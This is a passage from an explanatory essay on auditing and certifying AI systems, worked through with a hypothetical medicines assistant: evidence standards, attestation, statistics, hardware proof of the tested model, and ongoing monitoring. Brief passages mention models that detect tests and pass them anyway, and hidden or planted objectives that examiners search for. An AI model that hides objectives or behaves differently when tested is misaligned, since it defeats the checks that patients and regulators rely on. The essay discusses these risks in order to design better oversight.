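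Some proposals would partly protect developers from liability if they obtain a certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A patient, for example, would lose some of her right to compensation and gain very little safety.

Other critics think certification itself gives false comfort. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, compares paid certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies and switched to another if one was too strict. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he expects competing AI certifiers to apply the minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they can. He adds that assigning certifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods.

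In an experiment in Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random and later paid them for accuracy. But those auditors used established methods, while AI certifiers still have to invent many of theirs. Governments could fund work on new methods separately instead of relying on certifiers who compete for clients to do it.

The science of AI evaluation may also be too immature for certification. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford University, said results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents. These are good reasons not to certify a general-purpose system as "safe",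 but weaker reasons to refuse a certificate about one use of one version, such as one stating how often it gave patients dangerous answers in November.

Refusing all certificates also does harm, because hospitals and insurers will still have to decide whether to use these systems, perhaps based on advertising. But the critics are right that a bad certificate can be worse than none, because a hospital that trusts it may stop checking the system itself. Certifiers therefore need to be able to refuse an application, or grant a much narrower certificate than the maker requested, without losing their livelihoods.

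### The shortage of examiners

Demand for evaluators is growing faster than supply. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, with no settled source of funding.

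If five developers each released six major models a year, and each safety case took four person-months to review, ten full-time reviewers could review them all. But Barrett's team was reviewing a published argument, and testing a model directly takes far more work. Testing also requires specialists in fields such as biological weapons, and many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or own shares in them.

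Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting accounting firms work with small specialist groups. They would let people who hold shares in the audited company take part in the audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also warns against auditors producing many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. AVERI is a non-profit he co-founded to promote the auditing of frontier AI, and its funders include the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, so AVERI has an interest in the growth of the audit market.

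An audit costing $600,000 would add about 0.16 cents to the cost of each of the medicines assistant's 365 million conversations a year. For a rival with 1,000 conversations a day, the same audit would add $1.64 to each. To reduce that burden, a health authority could commission one examination of a model that many small makers share, then check only what each maker has added. If examiners are still scarce, the authority should give priority to the systems that could do the most harm, because reviewing every system superficially would occupy the same examiners and produce little evidence.

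### Minimum evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What the certificate may state |
|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | Logs that the certifier draws at random from the traffic she is certifying, in sufficient number; a grader whose miss rate she has measured; a check for missing records | The highest failure rate compatible with the sample, and the period it covers |
| Resistance claim | Attacks on the whole product by testers who adapt to its answers and have at least the skill, information and time that the claim gives the attacker | Who failed to break it, with what access and in how long |
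| Absence claim about an ability | Inside access: tests without safeguards, before and after the examiner trains the model on correct examples | That the ability did not appear under the stated effort |
| Absence claim about an objective or tendency | Inside access: training records, internal activity and earlier checkpoints, examined by people who have found planted objectives in other models | What the examiners searched and what they found |

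Without inside access, a certifier should refuse to certify that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, because a model that detects her tests could pass them all anyway. With inside access, she can write, for example, that four examiners searched an assistant's training records and internal activity for eight weeks and found no sign that it favours any manufacturer. She still should not write that the assistant "has no hidden objective". If the same examiners had earlier found nine of ten objectives that colleagues had planted in similar models, the certificate should include that figure.

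More dangerous uses call for more evidence. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from car safety that accounts for how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether someone could prevent it. If a pharmacist reads every answer before the patient does, a certifier could accept a higher failure rate and therefore a smaller sample. For systems that could cause severe harm, Barrett's team would always examine how the company develops and oversees the product as well as testing it.

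Certifiers should publish their evidence requirements before anyone applies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complains in *What Should Be Done*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the US government began restricting the release of the most capable models although nobody knew what standard they had to meet. In an earlier Hyperdimensional piece, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed imposing safety standards at the time because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. A bad standard could do harm, but an official who has to approve releases without one will either refuse everything or decide case by case.

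### When a certifier needs the maker's word

A certifier cannot prove from the maker's records that they are complete. She needs a signed statement from the maker listing the traffic it excluded, the tests it did not publish, the incidents it knows about and any other versions in use. She may also need the maker's word on parts of the training that left no record. Attestation is necessary in these cases because only the maker has the information.

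Attestation should never be the only support for a rate, resistance or absence claim, and an auditor should not accept it in place of a record she could inspect. If the maker says that no marketing leaflets went into the training data, she should ask for the list of sources and search it. If her conclusion depends on an attested statement being true, the certificate has to list that statement as a condition. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

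Employees must also be free to contradict the official statement. According to CNBC, OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. A certifier could ask the maker to agree in writing which staff she may question alone and what they may tell her.

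### Counting each piece of evidence once

A certifier can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the claim is true. Suppose the certifier compares the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 with a rate of 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 logs is 2.5 times as likely to be clean at the claimed rate. For reports from 200 randomly chosen users who had 4,000 clean conversations between them, and would have noticed any danger, the ratio is 1.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.5.

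That is correct only if the two sets contain different conversations. If all 4,000 are among the 10,000 logs, the users have told her nothing new and the ratio stays at 2.5. If half are, she has seen 12,000 different conversations, which gives 2.9. She should count distinct conversations before calculating the ratio.

Different conversations can still share a source of error. A grader that does not know about a dangerous drug interaction will miss it in both sets. The maker may also have removed embarrassing records from the archive. If the certifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the maker of an unsafe assistant would have done this successfully, the ratio from the archive cannot exceed 20, however many logs she reads. She would learn more from evidence from outside the archive, such as reports from poison centres.

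She can track this by noting beside each item which conversations it covers, who graded them, who supplied them and what must be true for it to count. Items that share an entry need a joint calculation, unless she uses only the strongest. Barrett's team found so much overlap among DeepMind's tests, and so much room for opinion about the probabilities, that it reported verbal judgements such as "weak confirmation" instead of numbers.

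### The certificate the assistant could earn

The certifier has the statements of 200 users whom the maker chose, 10,000 clean logs that the maker supplied, and a report by outside testers. Suppose the maker also hired the testers and she has not seen their transcripts. She could then sign something like this:

> This certificate, issued in November 2026, covers version 3.2 of the medicines assistant. The maker gave us records of 10,000 conversations in English, and our grader found no answer that recommended a dose above the licensed maximum or left out an essential warning. We did not choose these records and do not know whether they are typical. Even if they were a random sample and our grader missed nothing, up to 3 conversations in 10,000 could contain a dangerous answer, or 300 a day if the assistant has a million conversations a day. We therefore do not confirm the maker's claim of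 1 in 100,000. We gave no weight to the statements of 200 users, because the maker selected them. We have not seen the transcripts behind the testers' report, so we certify nothing about resistance to attack. We did not look for hidden objectives. This certificate ends on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the maker changes any part of the assistant.

The maker would probably not put this on its website. It could quickly earn a better one by letting the certifier draw 10,000 conversations herself. If they were clean and her grader reliable, she could certify a rate of at most 3 in 10,000 for the traffic she sampled. To earn a certificate for 1 in 100,000, it would need:

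- A definition of a dangerous answer that pharmacists apply consistently.
- About 678,000 conversations from version 3.2, which the certifier draws at random and in which she finds at most one dangerous answer.
- A trial showing that her grader catches at least 70% of known dangerous answers, including those about children and rare drug combinations.
- Test conversations that she can later trace in the archive, to check for missing records.
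- A signed list of excluded traffic, which the certificate would also exclude.

An evaluator could test 428,000 conversations and allow no failures, but an assistant with a true failure rate of one in a million would then fail the test about a quarter of the time. With a larger sample and one permitted failure, it would pass about 92% of the time.

### Proving which model the certifier tested

The maker could put the same version number on a different model. A stronger method is to record a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered. The certifier can publish the hash of the model she tested, but patients cannot check whether they are using that model.

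Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose solving this with secure hardware. Some processors can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. "Attestation" here has a technical meaning: the hardware signs a record of what it ran. The procedure has four steps:

1. The maker sends its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor sends in her encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material.
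2. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that contains the result and the hashes of the model and the test.
3. Both parties can point to this record in a public log.
4. When a patient later asks a question, the sealed area checks that the model has the same hash and returns a signed record with the answer.

The method would detect both accidental and deliberate substitutions. A patient could also keep the signed record to show a regulator that a certified model gave her a dangerous answer.

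The prototype is far too slow for a popular service. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on three standard tests, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At those speeds, a 200-token answer would take almost two minutes instead of one second. Each token also cost about 48 times as much at their prices. The 21.7-fold figure in their summary compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor without a sealed area. They expect secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

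Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. The team's design lets a maker test a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with proof that one came from the other. The two may still give different answers, so a certifier should test the model that patients use. The hash must also cover the filters, instructions and leaflet database. Even then, the signed record proves only which system was tested, not that the test was good.

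Until the hardware improves, a certifier can ask the live assistant a secret set of questions each week and compare the pattern of answers with the tested version's. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical signatures at level 2, but say researchers still need to establish the method's limits.

### Changes, monitoring and withdrawal

No agreed rule defines how large a change must be to void a certificate. For a continuing certificate, as opposed to the short one above, the certifier and the maker could agree on terms like these in advance:

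| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| The maker installs a new model | The certificate ends |
| The maker changes the standing instructions or a filter | The certifier suspends it until she has graded a new sample and repeated the relevant attacks |
| The maker updates a medicine leaflet by the agreed procedure | It continues if the assistant passes questions about that medicine |
| The maker opens the service to a new country or language | It does not cover the new users |
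| Someone breaks the assistant within the limits of a resistance claim | The certifier withdraws that claim |
| The maker stops supplying logs | The certifier suspends the whole certificate |

The certificate also needs an end date, because some changes go unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing the features of a company that change slowly, such as its governance, once or twice a year, examining each major release or serious incident when it happens, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously.

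For the medicines assistant, continuous monitoring could mean grading 10,000 random conversations a day. At the certified rate of 1 in 100,000, a perfect grader would find 0.7 dangerous answers a week on average. The certifier might suspend the certificate if she found four or more in a week. At the certified rate, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once every three years. If the rate rose tenfold, she would have a 92% chance of noticing in the first full week. If it doubled, the chance would be about 5% a week, so she also needs to add up the results over several months.

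Incident reports can reveal harm that does not appear in the logs. The maker should pass on complaints and reports from hospitals within a few days, and patients and employees should be able to write to the certifier directly. If three hospitals report problems with the same pair of drugs, the certifier should ask the assistant about that pair without waiting for the next sample.

Finding a problem does not oblige anyone to fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other supporting tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Buyers' contracts can be one such tool. A hospital could agree to use the assistant only while its certificate is valid, and an insurer could make cover depend on it. The certifier's contract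 should guarantee her fee for the full term, so that she loses no money by withdrawing the certificate.

People also need to be told when a certificate is withdrawn. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's auditor and latest findings. Whenever a patient opens the medicines assistant, it could check such a register and display the certificate's current status, including the date and reason for any suspension. A hospital that had printed the certificate in a brochure would still need a direct warning.
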